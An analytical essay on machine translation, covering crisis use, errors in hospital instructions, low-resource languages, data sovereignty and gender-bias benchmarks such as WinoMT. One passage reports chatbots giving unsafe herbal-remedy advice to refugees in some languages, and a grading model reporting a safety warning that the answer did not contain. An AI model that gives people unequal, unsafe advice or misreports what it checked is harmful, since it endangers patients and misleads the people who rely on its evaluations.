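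The police cases partly support this. Carmenates testified that he hadn't thought he could say no. The trooper still had Carmenates's licence and had kept him standing in the cold without a jacket. A flawless translation of "May I search your bags?" wouldn't have changed any of that, unless the trooper had also told him he could refuse.

An Ohio case involved the same problem without any software, so a better app would not have helped. In *State v. Arce* (Osowik, 2025), a driver held out his phone several times and asked an officer to let the person on the line interpret. The officer declined, questioned him in English and searched his car after he said "No problem". She then arranged an interpreter to read him his rights. The court found it inconsistent to say that he needed an interpreter for his rights but not for the search, and upheld the exclusion of the evidence, although one judge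 called it a close case.

Still, accurate translation would have prevented some of the harm. If Facebook had translated the Palestinian man's caption correctly, the police would have had the same power over him but no reason to detain him. A correct pronoun would have removed at least one reason to doubt the Afghan woman. Paullada shows that accuracy isn't enough, but not that it does little good. The argument is strongest for consent, where the problem is whether someone feels free to refuse, and weakest for a simple misreading.

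### When the alternative is no translation

Unlike the Kansas trooper, people responding to an emergency may have no interpreter to call. After the earthquake in Haiti in January 2010, which killed at least 100,000 people, a team at Microsoft built a system for Haitian Creole in 4 days, 17 hours and 30 minutes. They began with no knowledge of the language and no training data. They found the Bible and other texts, recruited a few native speakers to help translate and check the output, and eventually collected about 150,000 segments of text.

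Moorkens and colleagues report that relief workers used the system in the field, and that it scored almost 30 on BLEU from Creole into English and 18.3 in the other direction. Scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that relief workers could understand survivors better than survivors could understand them. This was unequal, but still much better than neither side understanding the other.

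During the Covid-19 pandemic, Andy Way and colleagues built eight free systems to translate health information between English and French, Italian, German and Spanish. The systems were comparable in quality to commercial services, and the team could improve them as users sent feedback. MT also spared human translators from distressing material. However, these four languages already had good commercial systems, so the project is less informative than the Haiti case about people who would otherwise have had no system.

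Moorkens and colleagues say that MT "can save lives" in a crisis. That is very plausible when a message gives a trapped person's location, but they don't estimate how many people it has saved. Benefits are as hard to count from individual stories as harms are. Moorkens and colleagues also cite research in which migrants and asylum seekers gained independence through MT, and other research in which immigrants were embarrassed when they repeated its errors. Taking a system away also disadvantages its users, as it did NHK's viewers when the broadcaster shut down its subtitles over the name of some islands.

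### Instructions for patients

Hospitals often have to choose between a quick machine translation and a human one that arrives after the patient has gone home. Researchers have measured errors in hospital translations, which gives a better idea of their frequency than any court case. In 2019 Elaine Khoong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 100 sets of emergency department instructions, 647 sentences in all, into Spanish and Chinese. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. They judged that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm.

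Those rates are per sentence, and a patient gets a whole set. If p is the chance of a harmful error in one sentence, the chance of at least one in a set of n sentences is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The sets averaged about six and a half sentences. If errors were spread evenly, about 12% of Spanish patients and 42% of Chinese patients would get at least one dangerous sentence. The real shares were probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in badly written or highly technical instructions.

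Breena Taira and colleagues tested more languages in 2021. They asked native speakers whether Google's translations of 20 common instructions kept the overall meaning:

| Language | Meaning kept |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 94% |
| Tagalog | 90% |
| Korean | 82.5% |
| Chinese | 81.7% |
| Farsi | 67.5% |
| Armenian | 55% |

One Armenian translation turned advice to take ibuprofen for pain into advice to take an "anti-tank missile". That error is almost harmless because it is so absurd, but a patient would have no reason to question an instruction to take a tablet twice as often as the doctor intended. The gap in accuracy between Spanish and Armenian is better evidence of unequal service than any single mistake, because the same instructions were translated into both languages. Both studies tested systems that Google has since replaced, so their figures are a poor guide to today's error rates.

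Many patients now skip translation and ask a chatbot in their own language, but the advice they get can depend on the language they use. In 2025 linguists compared answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small to questions that refugees might ask. One question was about an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who couldn't see a doctor. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports that the models offered herbal remedies in every test in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to list remedies and advised the person to get medical care.

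The linguists also tried using a Gemini model to grade the answers. The linguists themselves found differences in tone and empathy in 241 cases, while the model found them in 159. The model expressed no uncertainty in 655 evaluations, and it sometimes reported a safety warning that the answer didn't contain. A hospital that used one model to check another's translations could miss errors in the same way.

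### What the rules require

Moorkens and colleagues suggest matching the amount of automation to a text's value, its risk and how long people will use it. By that standard, a social media message can be translated by machine alone, while hospital instructions need careful human checking.

US health regulations from 2024 similarly require hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine output when the text is critical to a patient's rights or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source is complex or technical. The requirement would cover most of the instructions that Khoong and Taira tested.

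Rules for the rest of the federal government have moved in the other direction. An executive order from 2000 required agencies to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services. In March 2025 President Trump revoked it and made English the official language of the United States, though agencies may still offer services in other languages. In July 2025 the Justice Department advised agencies to consider the "responsible use" of AI and machine translation where the law allows it. This advice could lead offices to offer translation for the first time or to replace the interpreters they already use.

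In 2023 Britain's Home Office, facing a backlog of 117,000 asylum applications, sent some claimants a questionnaire instead of interviewing them with an interpreter. They had 20 working days to answer in English, using a translation app or whatever other help they could find, and risked refusal if they didn't.

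## Studies of language communities: who is served and who decides

Asylum seekers who had to answer the Home Office in English could all use a translation app, but it would probably have worked much better for Spanish speakers than for Pashto speakers. Researchers usually explain such gaps by calling some languages "low-resource", meaning that they have little digital text for a system to learn from. The term makes the shortage sound natural. Some speakers of these languages think history caused it, and not all of them want a technology company to fill it.

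### Why a language with 300 million speakers can be low-resource

Bengali has around 300 million native speakers and a long literary tradition, but researchers often class it as low-resource. In *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages*, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2024) say that a language's resource level depends on how much usable text developers can find online, not on how many people speak it. Both grew up speaking Bengali in Kolkata.

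Machine translation systems learn from text that people have to write, put online and, for parallel text, translate. Europarl gave early researchers parallel text in 11 languages, including Finnish, which has about five million speakers, but not Bengali. Researchers also relied on the Bible, which circulated in many colonised languages because colonisers brought Christianity along with English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The internet spread first in North America and Europe, so people there wrote much of the early web.

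Ghosh and Chatterjee also compare China's 420 million internet users with India's 81 million. Those numbers date from around 2010, so they may help explain which languages got a head start, but not how much people write in those languages now.

Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* reports that over 6,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages lack support across mainstream devices, operating systems, browsers and apps. People who can't type their language on a phone are unlikely to write much in it online.

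The label also depends on where the cutoff is set. Ghosh and Chatterjee call Swahili low-resource, while *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a report on a translation system from Meta, puts it in the middle. Writing in The Gradient, Paullada objects to the term itself because it describes what a data collector lacks. The speakers have plenty of idioms, jokes, fables and oral histories. A count of sentence pairs predicts fairly well how a system will perform, but it can't show whether speakers want the system.

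### Bengali pronouns and colonial history

The Bengali pronouns *shey*, *o* and *teeni* can each refer to a person of any gender. Ghosh and Chatterjee say they present no new data on how systems translate these pronouns. They rely mainly on the experiment by Ghosh and Caliskan, in which ChatGPT translated the neutral pronoun as "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses, and on their own use of translation software. In the same experiment, ChatGPT also made an error when translating from English to Bengali, rendering the singular "they" in "They are a doctor" as the plural *tara*.

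Their interpretation goes much further. They argue that these errors impose the English division into "he" and "she" on a language without it, and so continue the colonial habit of treating European languages as the norm. In their account, the translations hide women and non-binary people by defaulting to the male, and make languages with different grammars all look like English. Their example of the harm, a Bengali novel whose female doctor becomes a man in translation, is hypothetical.

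Colonial history explains the shortage of text better than it explains the bias in pronouns. Ghosh and Caliskan found much the same pattern in Thai and Turkish, though neither Thailand nor Turkey was ever a European colony. Finnish translations show this bias too. A simpler explanation is that the systems copied the most common English wording.

Ghosh and Chatterjee could reply that it still matters why English became the model for everyone else, and colonial history is clearly relevant to that question. But their chapter doesn't compare colonised languages with other languages that have similar pronouns and similar amounts of text, which would be necessary to show that this error affects colonised languages more.

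### How many languages the systems can translate

In 2022, Meta's No Language Left Behind project produced a system for 200 languages. According to Alastruey and colleagues, about 88% of people speak at least one of the 200 most widely used languages as a first or second language, so roughly a billion people don't. Their own system, from March 2026, supports more than 1,600 languages, though they count a language twice if people write it in two scripts.

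A system can support a language but translate it poorly. The team tested translation into English on Bible passages in 1,560 languages and estimated the quality on a five-point scale, where 2.5 roughly means that most sentences keep their core meaning. The main new model passed that mark for 440 languages, compared with 221 for No Language Left Behind four years earlier, but both reached 3.5, which the team calls "good", for only about 130. These figures may be too high, because they are estimates based on a single book, and the Bible supplied much of the training text for small languages.

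The next table gives chrF++ scores from a broader test of 275 languages. A higher score is better and means that a translation shares more short runs of letters and words with a reference translation.

| Sentence pairs available for training | Into English, 2022 system | Into English, 2026 system | From English, 2022 system | From English, 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 million | 61.5 | 65.1 | 62.9 | 60.7 |
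| 1 million to 50 million | 52.4 | 53.5 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 32.1 | 38.7 | 24.6 | 30.8 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 25.5 | 27.6 | 17.5 | 18.8 |
| Under 1,000 | 22.7 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 12.6 |

Languages that already had at least 40,000 sentence pairs gained the most. For languages with fewer than 1,000, the new system did slightly worse than the old one, even though the testers often had to run the old system as if the text were in a related language.

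The table also suggests that systems translate out of small languages better than into them. In human ratings, which are a better guide to this than chrF++, the strongest competing systems averaged 2.69 out of 5 when translating from lower-resource languages into better-resourced ones, and 1.61 in the opposite direction. Meta's system narrowed the gap, with 3.26 and 2.99, although each direction covered a different group of languages. Before Meta's system, outsiders could use software to understand small languages much better than the speakers could use it to understand outsiders. This helps an immigration officer reading someone's posts more than a patient reading instructions from a hospital.

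Automatic scores can also miss differences that matter to speakers. When systems that were supposed to write Egyptian Arabic produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, human raters marked them down, but the automatic scores didn't reflect this. A developer who relied on those scores could replace the way Egyptians talk with a more prestigious variety without noticing a problem.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, looked for a cause inside the models. A language model breaks text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and they measured how much of that vocabulary each language uses:

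TAR = different pieces used in the sample / all pieces in the vocabulary

Token activation rate (TAR) is the share of a model's vocabulary pieces that a set of texts in one language uses. In one model, 3,000 Arabic texts used 2,469 of 151,669 pieces, a rate of 1.63%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had low rates in nearly all the models, and translation scores fell for language pairs that included them. Across the models, the correlation between this rate and translation quality ranged from 0.32 to 0.72. A language with few pieces usually had little training text as well, so the correlation doesn't prove that a poor vocabulary causes poor translation. But developers fix the vocabulary before training, so choosing it is one of the ways they decide how well to serve Tamil's tens of millions of speakers.

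Qian and Scherrer also found lower scores for language pairs that don't include English. The texts could explain part of that difference, because the sentences for those pairs came from sources such as TED talks and Swiss government documents, while the sentences for the English pairs came from a translation competition.

### Machine-translated text as training data

In languages that people write little of online, much of the text on the web may be machine-translated. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, gathered 6.4 billion sentences, in 90 languages, that had at least one translation on the web. Of these translated sentences (not of all text on the web), 57.1% appeared in three or more languages. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations tended to be, which suggests that software had made them.

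Small languages had more of this material. A translated sentence in the ten best-resourced languages appeared in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for one in the ten least-resourced. Thompson and colleagues searched for the origins of some English sentences that appeared in eight or more languages. Most came from shallow articles, such as one giving six tips for new boat owners, probably written to earn advertising money. Someone who learned a small language from the web would learn a lot of translated filler. The web pages date from 2017 to 2020, so the study doesn't cover text that chatbots have added since.

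In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) audited the Yiddish part of mC4, a collection of web text that developers use to train multilingual models. Only 42.2% of the pages came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% were machine translations, and another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. A developer who counted every page as authentic Yiddish would have thought the collection had more than twice as much of it as it did.

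Katz and colleagues then assembled 915 million words of Yiddish, mostly from digitised books, and trained a model further on them. It beat other open models of similar size and wrote Yiddish that sounded less like German. That fits the idea that bad text had made the other models worse, but the new collection was also about three times as large as the Yiddish part of mC4, so cleaner text may not explain all of the improvement. Even this project had to use machine-translated questions for some of its tests, because nobody had written equivalents in Yiddish.

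Wikipedia has the same problem in its smaller editions. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* reports that Wikipedia's translation tool, MinT, covers more than 70 languages that other services don't, including 27 that have no Wikipedia yet. English Wikipedia bans machine translations that no person has checked and has thousands of editors to enforce the ban, but a small edition may have no one to enforce such a rule. Volunteers working on four African languages told MIT Technology Review that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

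Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed to its Wikipedia in twenty years. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reports the decision to shut the edition down, partly because translation software had filled it with nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

Ghosh and Chatterjee worry that wrong translations will go online, enter the next system's training data and become harder to correct. The Yiddish audit and the web study support the first two steps. There is less evidence on how much damage follows, and some researchers add machine-translated text to training data on purpose. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a model trained on good English web pages that software had translated sentence by sentence. The idea was that useful patterns survive imperfect translation,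 which could help languages with almost no text.

The two positions are compatible. A developer who translates carefully chosen pages knows where the text came from and can remove it later, unlike one who collects pages from the web. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) finds that software for spotting machine translation often fails on low-resource languages and unfamiliar translation systems.

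### Who should decide whether to collect a language

Supporters of wider language coverage treat it as a public good because one person's use of a translation system takes nothing away from anyone else. Earthquake survivors may need a system before anyone can organise a consultation. Microsoft, which describes projects in Inuktitut, Māori, Chichewa and Swahili, says that if developers share their methods and work with local experts, "every language can benefit". Speakers of an endangered language may also want software that lets their children use the language on a phone.

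Others think that each community should decide who, if anyone, collects its language, even if translation is useful. Ghosh and Chatterjee point out that people may refuse to take part because of what similar outsiders did to their community. They want researchers to give something back, for example by donating to schools that teach in an Indigenous language. But they recommend Meta's No Language Left Behind as a guide to working with speakers, so they don't object to every company project.

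In 2005, leaders of the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, unsuccessfully sued Microsoft over a planned version of Windows in their language, Mapudungun, and accused the company of "intellectual piracy". According to Paullada in The Gradient, Microsoft had worked with the Chilean government but had neither consulted the Mapuche nor asked for their consent.

The Mapuche leaders objected to who had authorised the use of their language in Windows, although a free language option looks harmless and some Mapuche might have liked it. Their legal position was difficult, because copyright normally protects particular texts, not a vocabulary or a grammar, and anyone may learn a language and write in it. Leaders who refuse on behalf of a people also refuse for members who disagree. Still, neither difficulty gave the Chilean government a better claim than the leaders had to speak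 for the Mapuche.

Māori have developed a more practical approach, focused on recordings and texts instead of the language as a whole. Advocates of Māori data sovereignty appeal to *rangatiratanga*, the authority that the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi guaranteed to the chiefs, and to *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. A guardian can set conditions on a recording without owning the language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, collected recordings from speakers to build speech recognition and kept control of them under its own licence instead of letting any company use them. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI*, a review of projects in Māori, Guaraní, Inuktitut and Irish, examines similar struggles over who controls the data.

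This approach works best before the text is public. Paullada asks whether a thousand sentences from the web might be enough to build a tool without anybody's agreement. That is probably too few for good translation, but the amount needed isn't enormous. Alastruey and colleagues started with an ordinary language model that could barely translate from English into 20 difficult languages. Extra training and a way to look up similar examples raised its average chrF++ score from 9.4 to 20.1, with only about 11,000 examples for one of the languages, Ngambay. A community that holds a collection of that size has bargaining power, but much less after putting the collection online.

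Published text can also belong to people who never expected it to be used to train a model. Katz and colleagues used the Yiddish Book Center's books under an agreement with the centre. They also used posts from two Yiddish forums that anyone could read without logging in, after removing usernames and other identifying details. Removing these details protects the writers' privacy, but Māori advocates are asking for more than privacy.

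### Large companies and the translators whose work they use

A few companies make most of the systems that these communities might accept or refuse. Moorkens and colleagues note that big breakthroughs tend to come from multinationals, which also rent out the computers that everyone else needs to run or adjust the largest models. GPT-4, one of those models, reportedly cost more than $100 million to build. They ask whether people want to depend on "just four massive providers". They don't give market shares, so their argument is mainly about who can afford to build such systems.

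Small teams can still adapt a model to their own language cheaply, as long as a large company keeps releasing models to adapt. Katz and colleagues trained their Yiddish model on one processor in about 207 hours, but they started from Llama 3.1, which Meta had already trained at far greater expense.

Translators also depend on the same companies, whose software now produces their first drafts and was trained partly on their past work. Moorkens and colleagues describe online platforms that impose badly paid post-editing on translators. The platforms also collect data on the work, which helps to automate more of it.

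Correcting a good draft cost the client about three cents a word, roughly a third of the normal rate, on the price list from Savoldi and colleagues' post-editing experiment. A translator would therefore have to correct nearly three words in the time it takes to translate one to earn the same. That may be possible with a good draft, but it leaves little time to check a fluent sentence against the source. One price list can't show what translators earn on average. Moorkens and colleagues call the reports of people leaving the profession anecdotal, and think the top of the market and technical jobs are doing better than the cheaper end.

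Translators also have uncertain rights over the texts they produce. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, treats a translation as a derivative work, subject to the original author's rights. Many researchers think translators should have some rights too, at least over creative translations and agencies' databases of past translations. Moorkens and colleagues say that no one has tested this in law, and that contracts or custom usually leave the data with large organisations. Translators' work can therefore be used to train a system without their being asked, and they may later be paid a third of their old rate to correct its output.

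### Whether participation changes decisions

Masakhane, a project for African languages, tries to put speakers in charge from the start. According to The Gradient, it aims to build language technology by and for Africans, and people without technical training help guide the research and choose the data. Participants thus supply sentences and also share in decisions that a company would normally make alone. Paullada calls the project a promising step, but gives no example of it changing what a large company built.

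Meta's project also needed speakers. The team learned that in many small language communities, older people speak the language best but know a national language such as Spanish instead of English, while younger people who know English speak the ancestral language less well. It therefore allowed translators to work between K'iche', a Mayan language, and Spanish. This was a sensible change that probably improved the data. But the speakers in the report appear as translators and raters, while Meta's researchers decided what to build and how to score it.

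Interviews and workshops like the Austrian one can reveal needs that counting sentences would not. But they tend to miss the people whose views matter most to a dispute over consent, because people who distrust researchers are unlikely to accept their invitations.

The ability to refuse is a harder test of speakers' participation. The Mapuche leaders tried to refuse but lost. Te Hiku Media could refuse companies because it held the recordings. In the Greenlandic case, the unwanted text stopped, but a Wikimedia committee made the decision, and anyone who had already copied the articles for training could keep them.

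## Frameworks for judging whether a translation system is fair

Language communities deciding whether to accept a translation system and hospitals deciding whether to buy one both need a way to judge whether it is fair. Unfairness in a translation is harder to spot than a spelling mistake. Social scientists have long had the same difficulty measuring intelligence and social class, and some computer scientists now borrow their methods.

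### From an idea to a number

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) introduced computer scientists to measurement modelling. It uses the word "construct" for anything people can't observe directly, such as fairness. To measure a construct, researchers define it, choose something observable to stand in for it, and state how the two are related. Then they check whether the resulting numbers measure the construct as defined. Computer scientists often skip the definition and treat the number as the construct itself.

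Even measuring height involves assumptions, such as whether shoes count. Each measurement is the true height plus an error:

ĥ = h + ε

Gender tests for machine translation can have errors that a longer test won't fix. If the program that reads the translations misses feminine forms more often than masculine ones, adding more sentences will only make the wrong result more precise. The average of many measurements with a good ruler comes close to the truth because the errors are as likely to be too high as too low. But on dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often than women and by more, so even a million profiles would give the wrong height difference between men and women.

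A system can be unfair because its developers chose a poor stand-in for what they wanted to measure. Some US healthcare providers used software to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The software predicted patients' future costs, which are easier to measure than their needs. But Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. A model could predict costs perfectly and still miss people who needed help. Developers of translation systems take a similar risk when they use overlap with a reference translation as a stand-in for usefulness, since a translation that gives the wrong dose of a medicine may differ from the reference by only one word.

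"Bias against women" in translation could mean that a system turns women into men more often than the reverse, that women spend longer correcting the output, or that readers come away thinking fewer women are doctors. WinoMT tests only for misgendering. Measuring the extra work requires timing editors, and finding out what readers believe requires asking them. A system could improve by one of these definitions without improving by the others.

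### Does WinoMT measure gender bias?

Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking a measure's reliability, meaning whether it gives similar results at different times. They mention an experienced New York teacher who got 6 out of 100 from a scoring model one year and 96 the next. They also divide construct validity into seven aspects, which the table applies to WinoMT.

| Aspect of validity | Question | WinoMT |
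|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes. *El doctor* for a woman is an obvious error |
| Content | Does the test cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Partly. It covers job titles in single English sentences |
| Convergent | Do the results agree with other sound measures? | Partly. A stricter score ranked three models in the same order, but on the same kind of sentences |
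| Discriminant | Do the results reflect something else by mistake? | Partly. A system may fail because it can't tell whom "she" refers to |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related facts outside the test? | Uncertain. A better score should mean less correcting for women |
| Hypothesis | Do the results support important claims about the concept? | Yes. Every system in the 2019 tests did better on stereotyped roles |
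| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | Mixed. Developers can use them to find errors, or train for the test |

Validity is a matter of degree and depends on what a test is used for. WinoMT provides good evidence that a system ignores "she" when translating "mechanic", but poor evidence that a system is fair to women in general. Stanovsky and colleagues called it only a proxy for gender bias and warned that a system could easily learn its sentences.

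*Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021) argues that job titles alone don't capture the complexity of language. Its larger test adds 20 adjectives and 42 verbs with gender associations, for a total of 70,686 sentences. This can show whether a verb changes the doctor's gender in translation, but the sentences are still artificial. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* points out that WinoMT also can't measure general quality because it has no reference translations, so a system could get every doctor's gender right, mistranslate the rest of each sentence, and still score well.

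The discriminant problem is less serious than it looks. Staliūnaitė and colleagues note that a pronoun can seem to refer to the subject of the sentence or to the nearest noun, regardless of gender. A system that resolves pronouns this way would lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. But WinoMT has equal numbers of stereotyped and unstereotyped roles, so the system's accuracy on both should fall by similar amounts, leaving the gap between them roughly unchanged.

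Research on language models shows why the convergent and predictive checks matter. In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) compared tests of which sentence a model assigns a higher probability with tests of what it infers from a sentence. Results from the two kinds of test correlated very weakly, as did results from different inference tests. They concluded that neither kind is better in all cases and recommended using both, along with tests of real applications.

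*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2025) tested ten models on two tasks that involved allocating limited resources. Common bias scores, including the average gap between groups, didn't reliably capture disparities in who received those resources. This is likely in part because an employer who interviews five people chooses from the top of the ranking, and two groups can have the same average but different numbers of people at the top. Averages could also mislead an asylum office, because a single mistranslated sentence can make an applicant seem inconsistent.

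### Faults in the test sentences

A test can also fail because its sentences are badly constructed. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four sets of sentences that researchers use to test for stereotypes. The title comes from a test item that begins "I really like Norweigan salmon" and continues with an exchange student who starred in either art shows or the football team. The item is labeled as a test for a stereotype about race, but Norwegian is a nationality, the word describes a fish here, and the student has no stated connection to Norway or the salmon.

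Other faults are easier to miss. One item compares "The mother was caring" with "The mother was mean". It can't detect the more harmful belief that mothers are more caring than fathers, because it changes the adjective rather than the parent. Elsewhere, the supposedly better alternative is worse, as in a pair about whether to "save" or "kill" the children of Ethiopia. A model that treated both as equally likely would get an ideal score.

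The study checked all 120 templates in Winogender, the smallest set, and samples of 100 tests from the others. The share of tests with none of the faults ranged from 0% in one part of StereoSet to 58% in Winogender. It was 38% and 22% for the two halves of WinoBias. WinoMT combines WinoBias and Winogender, so if these rates hold throughout, about 35% of its sentences are free of the faults.

That estimate is probably too harsh for translation. "The cleaner wrote to the manager and ask him for advice" contains a grammatical error, but any competent translator would still make the manager a man. Other faults do affect translation. In one sentence, the supervisor berated the accountant for "his" poor behaviour, and "his" is labelled as referring to the supervisor. In the matching sentence with "her", a system that correctly made the accountant a woman and the supervisor a man would lose a point.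 In another pair, a labourer wins an argument because "he" or "she" was "stronger", which mixes a stereotype about jobs with one about bodies.

Savoldi and colleagues add that sentences like WinoMT's can be read in more than one way. If a janitor dislikes a baker "because she always messes up the kitchen", "she" could just about be the janitor. Stanovsky and colleagues report that people agreed on roughly 95% of such sentences, so this ambiguity can't explain accuracy near 50%. It could matter for systems that score above 90%, where a few points might reflect disputed labels more than bias.

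### From a score to a decision

Even a valid score may not help anyone decide what to do. Delobelle and colleagues argued in 2024 that bias measures often produce results that people can't use to take informed action. A developer can't tell from a WinoMT accuracy of 53% whether to change the training text, tune the model or redesign the screen. A developer who learned that the system fails on female mechanics but not female librarians, and only in Italian, would at least have some idea where to look.

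For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems built on language models. No more than two of them used the same published test or tool. Some had found mislabelled examples, and others needed tests for workplace conversations. One complained that "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem. Another had similar concerns about machine translation benchmarks.

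Half of them distrusted public benchmarks because a model might have seen the answers in training. That worry applies to WinoMT, which has been online since 2019. Several gave low priority to harms they had no clear way to fix. This is understandable in a busy team, but it hides the harms that might justify not releasing a system.

Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems are. Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 possible participants, which led to only one of the interviews. They think people who had struggled with published tests were more likely to take part. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier report on the interviews, says that 11 of the 12 interviewees raised problems of validity and that two saw less commercial incentive to measure representational harms than other harms, such as poor service.

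Harvey and colleagues advise test designers to write a precise definition before building a test. Stereotypes, for example, can be negative, neutral or positive, so a test for insults would miss the stereotype that women are naturally caring. Gautam (2025), in *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP*, observes that researchers still regularly use words such as "bias" and "stereotypes" without defining them. Gautam's paper describes a university seminar and doesn't count how often this happens.

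*ConGA* (2026) gives an example of a fairness definition for translation. Annotators mark each English word for a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and number the people to track them through the sentence. The system has added a gender without justification if an ambiguous person becomes masculine or feminine in Italian, but not if the Italian word has the same form for both genders. Numbering the people also helps catch inconsistencies, as in one example where a single "you" is feminine in one half of an Italian sentence and masculine in the other.

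These rules contain value judgements. Under them, the masculine never counts as neutral, and a name alone doesn't establish someone's gender unless the person is a well-known public figure. A supporter of the Real Academia Española's position would reject the rule on masculines but, because the rule is explicit, could count the results again without it.

### Why one system can't satisfy every idea of fairness

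Suppose a system translates 1,000 English sentences such as "The nurse arrived late" into Spanish, where it has to choose between *la enfermera* and *el enfermero*. The English sentences don't specify the nurse's gender. Suppose also that 870 of the nurses are women and 130 are men.

| What the system writes | Women misgendered | Men misgendered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always feminine | 0 | 130 | 130 |
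| Feminine 87% of the time, at random | about 113 | about 113 | about 226 |
| A coin flip | 435 | 65 | 500 |
| Always masculine | 870 | 0 | 870 |
| Neutral wording | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If p is the share of women and q is the chance that the system writes the feminine, the share of people it misgenders is:

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

With p at 0.87, this equals 0.87 − 0.74q, so the total falls steadily as the system uses the feminine more often. Always using the feminine therefore produces the fewest mistakes. But that system misgenders every man, and a reader of all 1,000 translations would think that men never become nurses. Minimizing mistakes for engineers would usually mean translating all of them as men.

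Someone who wants the translations to reflect the workforce would choose the random 87% system. It misgenders equal numbers of women and men, but because there are fewer men, that amounts to 87% of the men and 13% of the women. A coin flip gives both groups the same error rate, 50%, but makes 500 mistakes. All four gendered systems are equally biased by the definition that Google's Johnson used, because each adds a gender to every sentence.

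A better model can't resolve this conflict as long as it has to guess a nurse's gender. If the English text used "he" or "she", a good system could get every nurse's gender right, and all these goals would be compatible. The calculation also leaves out non-binary nurses, whom every option except neutral wording would misgender.

Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar dispute over COMPAS, software that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Later research showed that a system can't meet both standards of fairness when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people in these disputes disagree about values, and that presenting the question as mathematics hides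 the choice from those it affects most. In the nurse example, the formula gives the consequences of each policy, but someone still has to decide whose errors matter.

### What can be done

Google Translate and DeepL show both masculine and feminine versions of some simple sentences, which is better than guessing. The number of versions doubles with each person whose gender is unknown. "The professor helped the kid" has four versions in Spanish, or nine with the newer forms *profesore* and *niñe*. A sentence about four such people has at least 16. With a menu for each person, the user would make four choices instead of comparing 16 sentences, but this wouldn't help a user who doesn't know the people's genders.

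Neutral rewriting lets a translator avoid specifying a person's gender. In Spanish, the ordinary phrase *el personal de enfermería*, "the nursing staff", works well on a hospital sign. But if only one nurse was late, "the nursing staff arrived late" wrongly implies that the whole department was, so a neutral translation can be less accurate. Language models can produce neutral Italian when given a few examples, although Savoldi and colleagues report that this ability varies greatly between models.

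Users of a chatbot can also specify the gender, for instance by adding that the nurse is a man. This takes little effort and often works, provided the user knows the gender and realises they need to state it. But it shifts the work to people who don't fit the default. A male nurse or a female engineer has to add the extra sentence every time, while most of their colleagues don't.

Human reviewers are good at catching a mistranslated dose because they can check it against the source. They are less useful when the source doesn't specify a nurse's gender, because they also have to guess unless they can ask the writer.

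The remaining option is not to deploy the system. This prevents its mistakes but leaves people with whatever they had before, which might be a good interpreter, a bilingual child or nothing. After the Haitian earthquake, even a mediocre system was better than no translation. US immigration officers, by contrast, could have stopped reading refugees' posts through Google Translate without leaving any refugee worse informed. Refusing to deploy makes most sense when mistakes are serious and hard to notice and the people affected have a decent alternative.

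### Is inclusive wording itself ideological?

Neutral wording misgenders nobody in the nurse example, but some people object that a translation should sound like ordinary writing in the target language. A reader who sees *niñe* for "kid" may notice the writer's apparent politics first, although the English writer expressed no view on gender. Critics can also object that a company whose software reaches a billion people shouldn't promote a reform that most speakers of a language haven't adopted. This objection deserves weight because many supporters of inclusive language make a similar complaint about the power of technology companies.

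Supporters of inclusive wording reply that masculine forms also convey beliefs. Savoldi and colleagues cite research suggesting that generic masculine forms, such as "mankind", can make people think of men as the typical human. A company that keeps a masculine default also spreads one usage to a billion people. Not all inclusive wording is radical. The European Parliament publishes guidelines on gender-neutral language, and few readers now see a political statement in "firefighter".

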